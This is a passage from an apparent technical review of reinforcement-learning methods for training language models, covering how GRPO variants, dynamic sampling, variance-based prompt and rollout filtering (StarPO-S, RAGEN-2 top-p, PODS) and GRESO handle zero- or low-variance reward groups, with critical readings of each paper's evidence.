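The eight-point gain was the largest of any single change. But dynamic sampling was added last, so we can't tell from this experiment what it would add to plain GRPO. The AIME set also has only 30 problems, and averaging over 32 attempts at each reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. Dynamic sampling also generates more rollouts per update, so the gain includes any benefit from the extra computation. Comparisons at equal generated tokens, discussed later, are less favourable to it.

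Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, removed zero-variance groups when training with Reinforce, the basic policy-gradient method. Their version gives each correct answer a weight of +1 and each wrong answer −1, with no baseline, so an all-wrong group still has a gradient, which makes every answer in it less likely. Using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and four rollouts per prompt, they compared the following changes.

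| Change to plain Reinforce | Gradient from all-wrong groups | Effect on training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all-correct groups | Yes | Little |
| Remove all-wrong groups | No | Largest gain |
| Remove both | No | Slightly better still, with steadier entropy |
| Remove both and divide by σ | No | Little further gain |
| Subtract the group mean | No | None, and more drift from the initial model |

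Reinforce-Rej, the version that removes both kinds of group, averaged 28.5% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.2% for plain Reinforce and 28.4% for GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Reinforce-Rej scored 56.4%, plain Reinforce 53.9% and GRPO 56.3%.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes from discarding all-wrong groups, not from normalising the rewards. This is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, where subtracting the group mean brought no gain even though it also sets the gradient of every all-wrong group to zero. The variants also differ in how they weight mixed groups and in how many rollouts they average over, and either difference could explain part of the result.

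The experiment gives a good reason not to penalise every answer in an all-wrong group equally, but much less reason to add a filter to GRPO, which already assigns those answers an advantage of zero. Reinforce-Rej and GRPO have nearly identical scores, which is consistent with this interpretation.

Khatri and colleagues tested the filter most directly. They trained an 8B model on mathematics with AdamW and no KL penalty, and dropped zero-variance groups without replacing them, so the filter could change little apart from the averaging denominator. They fitted a curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems as computation increased. In the first round of runs, which took about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, the curve levelled off at a higher pass rate with the filter than without it.

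They later tested each part of their final recipe by removing it and training for 16,000 GPU-hours. Putting the zero-variance groups back changed the fitted ceiling by no more than the 0.02 margin of error estimated from three repeated runs. Any remaining benefit was in how quickly training approached the ceiling. The longer test deserves more weight, and its result agrees with the arithmetic for a filter that mostly rescales the gradient.

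### KL and entropy terms on hard problems

The filter can matter more when the loss contains terms that don't depend on the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the KL penalty by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on 190 MATH problems that the model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the updates.

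This follows almost directly from the loss, since a zero-variance group has no other term. But it does show that these groups limit how far the model drifts and don't improve its answers. Whether a trainer should drop them depends on whether limiting drift is useful.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a case where the extra terms did harm, reported in *IsoCompute Playbook*. The loss could include a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems, one easy and one hard, with 256 problems per batch and 16 rollouts per problem. Before training, the model solved each easy problem in 30% to 60% of 16 attempts and each hard problem at most once.

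On the easy set, using both terms gave the highest reward because they kept the model from settling on a narrow range of answers too early. On the hard set, they made training unstable, and both entropy and answer length could grow out of control. The high rate of all-wrong groups probably contributed, because these groups provide no reward gradient to counteract the entropy bonus. A group of 16 answers is all wrong about 36% of the time when the problem's pass rate is one in sixteen, and always when the model never solves the problem.

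Cheng and colleagues then removed the KL and entropy terms from zero-variance groups. Training became more stable, but the entropy still exploded when the model occasionally found a correct answer. The filter keeps groups that contain such an answer, and GRPO gives a single correct answer among 16 rollouts an advantage of 3.87. Removing both terms from the loss for all groups gave the most stable training and a higher reward. Their final recipe uses no zero-variance filter on either set.

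In some set-ups, though, keeping the groups with identical rewards stabilises training. Trainers often make several passes over the same rollouts before generating new ones. After the first pass, the groups with mixed rewards have moved the model away from the version that produced the rollouts. If the loss penalises distance from that version, the groups with identical rewards now have a gradient that pulls the model back towards it.

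*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that masking zero-variance groups made GRPO substantially worse with four passes per batch. This is one test under particular settings, but it shows that these groups are not always useless. A trainer who wants to filter them could drop them only from the reward term and keep the penalty on their rollouts.

### Getting a signal from the discarded groups

Some researchers object to discarding rollouts that have already cost so much to generate. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), by the Shopee LLM Team, makes this case for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, where each rollout is especially expensive. Its training method tries to prevent zero-variance groups in three stages:

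1. Before training, remove prompts that smaller models consistently solve, and then sample more rollouts for each remaining prompt.
2. Add penalties for length and repetition to the reward, so that answers with the same verdict can receive different scores.
3. For the 5% or so of groups that still have zero variance, replace the zero advantages with values from another method, RL-ZVP.

The larger groups reduced the zero-variance rate by 17%, but that rate doesn't measure how much the model improved, and the extra rollouts take more compute. When Khatri and colleagues varied the group size between 8 and 32 while keeping the total rollouts per batch fixed, the training curves hardly changed.

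Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups worked better as the computing budget grew, up to 512 rollouts per problem on the easy set. But eight rollouts on a problem with a pass rate of 0.3 already include both successes and failures 94% of the time, so most of the benefit on that set must have come from something other than avoiding zero-variance groups. On the hard set, where such groups are common, the best group size was smaller because very large groups used many rollouts on problems that the model never solved.

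The added penalties create variance that may not reflect differences in correctness. Suppose all eight answers are correct and one loses 0.01 for length. After GRPO divides by σ, that answer has an advantage of −2.65, the same as a wrong answer would get among seven correct ones. The model then learns to avoid a slightly long answer as strongly as it would learn to avoid a mistake. A trainer can limit this by leaving out the division by σ, as Dr. GRPO does.

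RL-ZVP, introduced by Le and colleagues in 2025, gives each token in a zero-variance group an advantage based on the entropy of the model's probabilities at that position. Entropy is high where the probability was spread over many possible next tokens. The method treats these as the points where the answer could have gone differently.

Calling this a recovered signal is theoretically questionable. When the baseline is the group mean and advantages are not divided by σ, the mixed groups already supply the whole expected gradient of p, up to the constant factor (G − 1)/G. If the model never solves a prompt, the gradient of p is zero, so any update from that prompt must come from something other than the reward. RL-ZVP therefore changes the training objective. That change may still help if high entropy marks the tokens that matter.

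The evidence on that point is thin. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to a GRPO set-up for Qwen3.5 models with 0.8B and 2B parameters. After training, the models scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher than before on text, image and video tasks, but those gains include the effect of GRPO itself. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that a token's entropy doesn't indicate whether the token is right, and proposes contrastive policy optimisation (CPO), which uses a contrast-based estimate of each token's correctness instead. CPO scored 3.2% higher on average than RL-ZVP when both trained only on zero-variance groups. Both papers propose rival methods, so neither is a neutral test of RL-ZVP.

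ERPO, the method in *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), instead adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, according to each prompt's history. More varied answers can turn an all-correct group into a mixed one. ERPO improved average and majority-vote accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks. But some of the new failures may be mistakes the model would rarely make at its normal temperature, and learning to avoid those is less useful.

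### Stopping a group midway

In tasks with many turns, the trainer can also save computation by checking rollouts before they finish. Zhai and Wang tried this on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each group had eight rollouts of up to 30 steps, and generation took about 95% of the training time.

Their method pauses each group after step 10 and compares the eight sequences of actions. For every pair, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then divides the count by the length of the longer sequence. If the average over all pairs is below 0.12, the trainer stops the group and leaves it out of the update. Rollouts this similar may all be heading for success or all be stuck in the same loop, but either way they will probably earn the same reward.

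In a set of 100 completed groups, 39 had zero variance. The rule would have stopped 21 groups, 17 with zero variance and 4 mixed, and saved 14.0% of the generated action tokens. Even a perfect rule could have saved only about 26% at this point, since a third of each rollout was already complete. A stricter threshold of 0.05 would have stopped nine groups, all with zero variance, and saved 6.0%.

Zhai and Wang then ran 60 rounds of training with four random seeds. Training finished 10.7% faster with the rule, and the success rate on 50 unseen tasks was 2.5 percentage points higher. The speedup is well supported, since its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The gain in success rate is much less certain, because 2.5% of 50 tasks is little more than one task.

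They attribute that gain to less dilution of the gradient by rollouts with zero advantage. The share of these rollouts fell from about 40% to 28%, which should make the average gradient 1.20 times as long, and they measured 1.16 times. But if these runs used AdamW, as their smaller training test did, the optimiser would have cancelled most of a steady increase in gradient length, so the increase is a weak explanation for the better results.

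The rule also changes the weight of some prompts, because it can discard a group whose rewards would have been mixed. All four of its mistakes in the set of 100 came from one type of task, in which the rollouts began with the same drawer-by-drawer search and diverged only later.

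## Keeping only the rollouts whose rewards vary most

Some trainers remove groups of rollouts with low reward variance as well as those with none. A low-variance group still has a reward gradient, so dropping it changes what the model learns from. Supporters of this filtering argue that low-variance groups make a model's reasoning collapse and that their small differences in reward are mostly noise. A related method keeps every prompt but trains only on each prompt's highest- and lowest-reward rollouts.

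### Collapse in small agents

The argument about collapse comes from training agents, models that act over several turns and see the result of each action before choosing the next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on three small games:

- In the bandit game, the agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one with a higher average payoff.
- In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one bad move can make a puzzle unsolvable.
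- In FrozenLake, it crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. A move goes in the intended direction one time in three and otherwise slips sideways.

They also trained a 3B model on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In each training step, they generated 16 rollouts from each of 8 starting positions.

Runs on the games often improved at first and then collapsed. The model's reasoning was varied early on but later consisted of near-identical phrases, a failure the researchers call the Echo Trap. In FrozenLake with PPO, the standard deviation of rewards within groups dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Sokoban both fell together near step 10, so the drop in standard deviation gave no warning. Such a drop is also ambiguous, because the standard deviation falls when a model learns to solve a task every time.

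Their remedy, StarPO-S, ranks the prompts in each batch by the standard deviation of their returns and, by default, trains only on the top 25%. In FrozenLake with PPO, keeping 75% of the prompts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% avoided it. The filter helped less with GRPO, which remained less stable. It made little difference on WebShop, where rewards varied widely within groups throughout training.

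The number of updates may explain part of the FrozenLake result. Each step generated 128 rollouts, and the trainer used 32 per update, so it made four updates per step. If the filter left that batch size unchanged, keeping 75% of the prompts gave three updates per step and keeping 50% gave two. In that case, training collapsed after about 400 updates without the filter and about 420 with the 75% filter, while the 50% run made at most 400 updates, since training lasted no more than 200 steps. A run that kept the same number of prompts at random would separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of fewer updates.

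StarPO-S also removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit. Wang and colleagues found that these two changes delayed collapse without the filter, so any difference between StarPO-S and the original method reflects the combined effect of all three changes.

*POLO* (2025), which trained a model to improve candidate drug molecules over several turns, adds a little support. Without filtering, the model's responses grew to 2,500 tokens after step 35 and became repetitive, while with filtering they stayed near 1,000. The filter selects "high-quality" rollouts in two stages, so the result supports filtering in general more than ranking by variance.

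*TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) used the 25% filter as the baseline for its own method. The baseline showed no gradient spikes on Sokoban, but these runs also left out the KL penalty and used the looser clipping. On FrozenLake, generating four times as many rollouts raised the baseline's success rate from 48.7% to 49.8%, a gain smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

### Template collapse

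Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, offer a fuller account of the collapse. Many of the same researchers worked on both papers. They separate two ways in which reasoning can vary: between rollouts of the same prompt, and between prompts. If X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning, then

H(Z) = H(Z | X) + I(X; Z)

H(Z) is the total entropy of the reasoning, and H(Z | X) is its entropy within a prompt. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt it answers.

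*Template collapse* means that I(X; Z) falls while H(Z | X) stays high. For example, a Sokoban agent might describe its plan in many wordings, none of which depends on where the boxes are. A trainer who monitored only entropy within prompts would not detect the problem.

Exact mutual information is out of reach for long texts, so the researchers estimate it from the training batch:

1. Take a piece of reasoning that the model wrote for one prompt.
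2. Compute how probable the same text would be after each of the other prompts in the batch.
3. Compare its log-probability per token after the right prompt with the figure for the average over all prompts.

The difference is near zero when the text fits every prompt equally well. A simpler version measures how often the right prompt makes the text most probable. With eight prompts, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

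In their runs, mutual information fell before the success rate did. Across runs with different settings, one version of this measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information therefore looks like the better monitor, but 0.39 is a modest correlation and doesn't show that losing mutual information causes failure. They also treat shorter reasoning as a symptom of template collapse, but reasoning became shorter in all eight runs they chart, including a Sokoban run with their filter.

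### Why low variance might erase the prompt

The proposed cause begins with a limit on the reward gradient from one prompt, much like the Mσ limit described earlier. Write s for ∇log π(y | x) and take the average reward as the baseline. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|g_task| = |E[ (R − E[R]) · s ]| ≤ √E[ (R − E[R])² ] · √E[ |s|² ] = C·√Var(R)

where C is the typical length of s. When the rewards hardly vary, the reward gradient must be small. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus, however, act on every prompt whatever its rewards. According to *RAGEN-2*, they therefore dominate the update on low-variance prompts and push the model towards reasoning that ignores the prompt.

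The researchers sorted prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance and measured the gradients in each. The reward gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat.

The inequality holds when the trainer doesn't divide advantages by σ. GRPO does, so its limit is C, which doesn't depend on the variance. For rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO update still shrinks with σ, as Bay and Yearick's formula showed. For continuous rewards, it may not shrink, because halving every difference in reward also halves σ and leaves the advantages unchanged.

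The claim about the KL penalty is harder to accept, because the penalty pulls the model towards the reference model's answers to the same prompt, and those answers depend on the prompt. *RAGEN-2* also proves that a model sufficiently close to the reference keeps nearly the same mutual information. The entropy bonus is a more likely cause, since it rewards variation among answers to the same prompt but not differences between answers to different prompts.

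But if either term were the main cause, changing its strength should change the mutual information considerably. When the researchers tried a range of strengths for both terms, entropy changed more than mutual information, and few settings combined high mutual information with clearly better results.

The bucket measurements are also consistent with another explanation. According to the main text, the reward gradient nearly vanishes in the lowest buckets, but according to the chart's caption, substantial gradients remain there and carry almost no useful signal. These gradients could come from noise. In PPO, for example, errors in the second network's predictions produce non-zero advantages even when all the rewards are equal. Such noise would also be a reason to filter, but the KL and entropy terms would not be its cause.

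### Choosing prompts by their share of the variance

The filter in *RAGEN-2* ranks prompts by reward variance and adds them from the top until they account for a share ρ of the batch's total variance, usually 90%, so the number of prompts kept can vary between batches. The researchers call this top-p filtering, after a similar rule for choosing the next token.

Suppose a batch has eight prompts with 16 rollouts each and rewards of 0 and 1.

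| Prompt | Correct | Variance | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 16 | 0.250 | 41% |
| B | 4 of 16 | 0.188 | 72% |
| C | 2 of 16 | 0.109 | 90.3% |
| D | 1 of 16 | 0.059 | 100% |
| E to H | 0 or 16 of 16 | 0 | 100% |

The rule keeps A, B and C. It drops E to H, which have no reward gradient, but it also drops D, a hard problem that the model has just solved once. At its default of 25%, StarPO-S would keep only A and B.

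Whether the rule keeps D depends on the rest of the batch. If D were the only mixed group, it would account for all the variance and the rule would keep it. So the earlier result doesn't apply here: each prompt's chance of passing the filter no longer cancels out of the expected gradient, and top-p filtering shifts weight towards evenly split prompts.

The selection also depends on whether the rule adds up variances or standard deviations. Both rank the prompts in the same order, but with standard deviations prompts A to C hold only 84% of the total, so the rule would also keep D. *RAGEN-2* defines the rule with variances, but some of the values it labels as variances appear to be standard deviations. A solved Sokoban puzzle earns about 11 points more than a failed one, so one success in eight rollouts would give a variance of about 15. The highest value listed for groups of eight is 6.0,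 which is close to the standard deviation for four successes and four failures.

### Where the filter helped

The main experiments compared success rates with and without the filter on four tasks. MetaMathQA contains mathematics questions, and in Countdown the model combines given numbers to reach a target. This version of FrozenLake is much less slippery, with only 2% of moves going astray. Each cell below shows the percentage success rate without and then with the filter, and the last row gives the average change in percentage points. Training used PPO unless the table names another algorithm.

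| Model | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 10.0 → 9.8 | 23.0 → 22.3 |
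| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.0 → 23.2 | 36.5 → 38.1 | 80.3 → 87.3 | 56.6 → 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 22.5 → 36.7 | 83.6 → 85.9 | 91.2 → 91.6 | 96.3 → 95.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 24.4 → 43.2 | 84.6 → 84.4 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 99.2 → 98.0 |
| Average change | +10.7 | +1.5 | +3.2 | +0.5 |

Success rose in 26 of the 36 comparisons and fell in eight. Most of the overall gain comes from Sokoban. On the other tasks, many changes are only one or two points, which is within the sampling error of a 512-problem test. Two other comparisons used a 3B vision-language model, whose success on FrozenLake rose from 16.0% to 69.5% with text input and from 19.5% to 79.0% with images. These large gains suggest that the unfiltered runs hardly learned the game.

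Every figure in the table is the highest success rate at any point in training, so the table doesn't show whether a run later collapsed, which is the problem the filter is meant to solve. Training also stopped early if the reward variance stayed below 10% of its initial level for five steps, which may have given some unfiltered runs less time to reach a high score.

The size of the Sokoban gain is also uncertain. Elsewhere in *RAGEN-2*, the unfiltered 3B model scores 15.6% or 17% instead of 12.9%, and the filtered one scores between 23.6% and 38% with nominally the same setting. Some of the gain may come from starting with an unfavourable split of 8 puzzles and 16 rollouts each. The filter reached 23.6% with that split, but training on 128 puzzles with one rollout each gave the same score without a filter. (PPO can learn from single rollouts because it doesn't need a group for its baseline.)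 With 32 puzzles and 4 rollouts each, the filter raised success only from 24.2% to 27.4%.

Each training step took 26% to 41% less time with the filter because fewer rollouts went through the parameter update.

### Tests of the explanation

Wang and colleagues tested whether variance itself matters by training four runs on Sokoban, each using only one quarter of every batch, ranked by reward variance.

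| Quarter of the batch | Reported variance | Success | Mutual-information measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest variance | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

Success drops only once, between the second and third quarters, although they describe it as declining steadily. The two lowest quarters perform alike even though their mutual information differs, and the gap between the top two is within sampling error. This is good evidence that the model learns little from groups with almost no variance, but weak evidence for preferring the highest variance to a moderate one. If the reported figures are standard deviations, the second quarter would consist largely of groups with only one or two successes, or one or two failures, in 16 rollouts, and these were about as useful as evenly split groups.

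In another Sokoban comparison, training on the half of each batch with the highest variance gave 44% success, compared with 29% for the half with the lowest variance and 17% for the whole batch. The lowest-variance half still brought nearly half of the gain, so something besides high variance must contribute, or the results vary a lot between runs. Ranking by variance did better than ranking by entropy or by answer length, which gave 20% and 16% and didn't prevent collapse. Keeping only the highest-variance quarter, the default in StarPO-S, gave 22%, so stricter filtering was not always better.

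The researchers also tried selecting rollouts instead of prompts. They kept all eight puzzles in the batch but only the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts of each, 64 out of 128. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. If low mutual information were holding these agents back, success should have fallen too. Selecting prompts raised success to 23.6% and mutual information to 1.80.

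FrozenLake provided a test of variance that comes from luck, because the researchers varied the game's randomness from 0% to 100%. Success fell with and without the filter as randomness increased. The filter kept a clear advantage up to 50% and lost it at 80% to 100%. This fits the earlier point that variance due to chance doesn't identify prompts the model can learn from. But the advantage might also have shrunk because heavy randomness limits how much any training method can gain.

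Finally, they propose that a trainer check a single batch by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances by their mean. A high ratio means that rewards vary much more on some prompts than on others, so the filter can separate them. The ratio was 1.29 and 1.16 in two Sokoban set-ups, where the filter raised success by 4.6 and 3.2 points. It was 0.33 for FrozenLake with GRPO, where the filter lowered success by 5.0 points.

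Three set-ups, two of them from the same game, are too few to establish the rule, but the FrozenLake case is still informative because its batch had no zero-variance groups to remove; the lowest value was 0.22. Every group the filter discarded had a usable range of rewards, and training on the rest gave a worse result.

### When small differences in reward are noise

Sokoban's reward scheme may explain why a low-variance filter works so well there. Each action subtracts 0.1 points, so rollouts that all fail can still have slightly different returns. Suppose 15 of 16 failed rollouts score −1.0 and the other, which took one action fewer, scores −0.9. A filter that removes only groups with identical rewards would keep this group. After GRPO divides by σ, the shorter failure has an advantage of +3.87, the same as a single success in a group of 16 would have. The effect would be much smaller with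 PPO, which doesn't divide by a group's σ. A filter that also removes groups with small reward differences would discard this group.

The continuous scores of a learned grader cause the same problem. Suppose the scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If eight answers are equally bad, their scores still have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and dividing by it turns the errors into advantages of around ±1. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.3, the same errors change the advantages by only about 0.07. The paragraph-revision experiment described earlier, whose training collapsed, had groups of equally bad answers.

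*RAGEN-2* puts a lower limit on the resulting error. If σ_noise is the standard deviation of the random part of the reward, the mean squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate for one prompt is at least

(1/G) · ( σ_noise² / Var(R) ) · E[ |s|² ]

The middle factor is the share of the reward variance that comes from noise. In the example, this share is about 0.4% for the varied answers and 100% for the equally bad ones. Low variance is harmful here only because the amount of noise is fixed, so noise makes up a larger share of the variance when the total is small.

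A related result in the same paper is less useful because it can't show that noise dominates the gradient for any group, although the paper concludes from it that noise dominates when reward variance is low. The result is an upper bound of √G·√Var(R)/σ_noise on the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. Var(R) includes the noise variance, so the bound is never below √G, which is 4 for 16 rollouts.

When rewards are 0 or 1 and the verifier is reliable, there is little reason to drop groups with low but non-zero variance. The lowest non-zero variance occurs when a group has exactly one success or one failure, and that reward gap reflects a real difference in correctness. Dropping rare successes may also narrow what the model explores, as a later section discusses.

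Ranking by variance also can't favor harder prompts, because a prompt with a pass rate of 0.2 has the same variance as one with a pass rate of 0.8. *ReNCE* (2026), which trains with a different loss from GRPO, keeps a prompt only if at least half, but not all, of its rollouts are wrong. This worked significantly better than removing only zero-variance groups.

### Keeping the best and worst rollouts of each prompt

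Variance can also guide the choice of rollouts within a group. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), on training models to use software tools, keeps a group only if its reward variance exceeds a fixed threshold. From each remaining group, it then keeps the rollouts whose advantages are large, whether positive or negative.

Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, select only within groups. Their method, policy optimisation with down-sampling (PODS), responds to a mismatch in hardware use. A processor can generate many short answers at once at little extra cost, but updating the parameters needs far more memory. In their measurements, generating 512 rollouts per processor instead of 8 made each token 21 times cheaper in time, while updates ran out of memory above 32 rollouts per processor. PODS therefore generates many rollouts and trains on few:

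1. Generate n rollouts for a prompt and score them.
2. Choose the m rollouts whose rewards have the largest possible variance.
3. Recompute the mean and standard deviation from those m rollouts alone.
4. Compute the advantages and update the model.

Checking every subset would take too long: there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 rollouts from 64. But the best subset always consists of some number k of the highest rewards and the m − k lowest. To see why, suppose a subset includes a reward r that is no higher than the subset's mean μ, and leaves out another that is lower by d. Swapping them changes the variance by

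(d/m) · [ 2(μ − r) + d(1 − 1/m) ]

which is never negative. The same holds for swapping upwards from above the mean. Repeating such swaps empties the middle, so the trainer only has to sort the rewards and compare m + 1 candidates.

Suppose eight rollouts have rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, and m is 4.

| Rollouts taken from the top | Rewards kept | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.043 |
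| 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 1 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.7, 1 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0, 0.6, 0.7, 1 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1 | 0.035 |

PODS keeps the two best and the two worst rollouts, whose rewards have nearly twice the variance of the full group's (0.089). When rewards are 0 or 1, it keeps m/2 correct and m/2 incorrect rollouts. If there are fewer than m/2 of one kind, it keeps all of that kind.

### What the selection changes

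Choosing rollouts by their rewards biases the update, because the chosen rollouts are not a fair sample of the model's answers. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, 2 of 16 rollouts are correct, and m is 4. PODS then keeps both successes and two of the failures. If it picks the failures at random, the average direction of the correct rollouts minus that of the incorrect ones stays the same in expectation, and only the multiplier σ changes, from 0.33 to 0.5. For a prompt with 8 of 16 correct, σ is 0.5 with or without the selection.

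PODS therefore gives lopsided prompts more weight relative to half-solved ones than GRPO does. StarPO-S and top-p filtering do the opposite, even though all three methods select for high variance.

The recomputation in step 3 matters for the same reason. If the advantages came from the full group, the two successes would have +2.65 each and the two remaining failures −0.38 each. They would sum to +4.5 instead of zero, so the update would favour whatever the kept rollouts have in common. Xu and colleagues tried both versions and got higher accuracy by recomputing.

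With graded rewards, dropping the middling rollouts can change the direction of the update too. In the example with eight rewards, the answers that scored 0.4 to 0.6 no longer contribute to the update. If the grader is noisy, the most extreme scores are more likely than average to contain large errors, so selecting them also risks concentrating training on the grader's mistakes. This risk is inferred from the selection rule. The PODS experiments didn't test it because they scored answers with fixed rules for correctness and format.

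### How much faster PODS trains

The experiments used 3B and 7B models on mathematics and chemistry questions. PODS reached 99% of GRPO's peak accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times faster in training time.

In the four of the six comparisons that used a single processor, PODS generated two to eight times as many rollouts per prompt as GRPO, and the speed-ups were 1.8 to 3.0. Part of this gain comes from finding rare successes. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 gives a group with both successes and failures 56% of the time with 16 rollouts and 96% of the time with 64, and PODS always keeps the few successes it finds. In the comparison with the 3.0 speed-up, PODS also trained on more rollouts per prompt than GRPO, 16 instead of 8.

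The two set-ups with eight processors better isolate the effect of selection, because both methods generated 512 rollouts per prompt. GRPO trained on all of them, while PODS trained on 128. PODS was 1.7 times faster in both set-ups.

On school-level mathematics, keeping the maximum-variance subset gave higher accuracy than keeping random rollouts, evenly spaced ones or only the best. Generating more rollouts helped up to about 64 per prompt. Reducing m, the number of rollouts kept, had little effect on accuracy until m reached 4 or less.

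The speed-up depends on updates being slow relative to generation. These experiments limited sequences to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. In the GRPO runs by Yoo and colleagues, updates took only 9% to 21% of the time for each step. Training on a quarter of the rollouts would have shortened those steps by at most 7% to 16%, so the model would have had to learn more from each update for PODS to achieve a large speed-up.

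*Expand and Prune* (Ge, Huang et al., 2025) applied the same selection rule to image generators, with a continuous reward from a model of human preferences. Most rewards in a group were close to the group's mean. Training on the subset of 12 images, out of 24, whose rewards had the largest variance gave better results than training on all 24. The rewards of a random 12 were still clustered near the mean.

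They then moved the selection into the generation process. The image generator turns random noise into a picture over ten steps. The trainer starts 48 images and estimates their final rewards at steps 5 and 7, keeping 24 images after the first estimate and 12 after the second. This ran 1.26 times faster than ordinary training with 24 images and raised the preference score from 23.3 to 24.0. Unlike PODS, this method also avoids some of the computation needed to generate the samples it discards, but it depends on a usable early estimate of the final reward.

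## Predicting a prompt's pass rate from its past results

To select prompts before generating rollouts, the trainer has to predict each prompt's pass rate. The rewards already produced in training are the data that take the least compute to obtain, since using them requires no extra generation and only a few stored numbers per prompt. But these rewards come from earlier versions of the model, and a prompt gets new ones only when the trainer selects it again.

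### Skipping prompts with a zero-variance streak

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced GRESO in *Act Only When It Pays*. It predicts only whether a group will have zero variance. They tracked the training prompts of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over successive epochs (full passes through the training set). In a typical epoch, over 90% of the prompts that gave a zero-variance group had also given one in an earlier epoch. About 20% of the prompts that had given a zero-variance group in an earlier epoch now gave a mixed group.

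These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because most groups in that run had zero variance. Late in training only about 20% were mixed, so a past zero-variance group did little to distinguish one prompt from another. The filter's results are stronger evidence. In a run with a 1.5B model, the share of mixed groups fell to about 20% under dynamic sampling but stayed above 70% with GRESO.

GRESO counts z, the number of zero-variance groups that a prompt has given in a row. When the prompt next comes up, the trainer generates rollouts for it with probability

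eᶻ

where e is a base rate that starts at 50%. One zero-variance group therefore halves the prompt's chance, and three in a row cut it to 12.5%. A mixed group resets z to zero.

The trainer keeps separate base rates for all-correct and all-wrong streaks and adjusts them after every step. If all-correct groups exceed their target of 8.3% of the groups generated, their base rate falls by one percentage point; otherwise it rises by one. The target for all-wrong groups is higher, at 16.7%, because hard prompts seem more likely to become useful as the model improves.

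Neither base rate e can fall below 5%, but a prompt's chance of being selected is eᶻ, which can fall much lower. When e is 5%, a prompt with three zero-variance groups in a row has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being selected each time it comes up.

Even at a base rate of 50%, a hard but solvable prompt can drop out. If U is its chance of giving a mixed group, it reaches a streak of z with probability (1 − U)ᶻ and then waits 1/eᶻ turns on average for its next attempt. The average number of turns between mixed groups is therefore

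Σ ( (1 − U)/e )ᶻ, summed over z = 0, 1, 2, …

With eight rollouts and a pass rate of 0.1, this comes to about seven turns, compared with fewer than two if the trainer never skipped the prompt. With a pass rate of 0.05, the sum is infinite. This calculation holds e and the pass rate constant, but both change in real runs. The base rate for hard prompts rose again later in training, and some prompts that the model had always failed were sampled again and gave mixed groups.

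Zheng and colleagues compared GRESO with dynamic sampling, not with plain GRPO. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and total time for 1,000 training steps.

| Model | Accuracy, dynamic sampling | Accuracy, GRESO | Hours, dynamic sampling | Hours, GRESO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4% | 48.5% | 52.6 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.0% | 60.5% | 101.9 | 72.7 |
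| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.8% | 57.5% | 178.0 | 88.3 |

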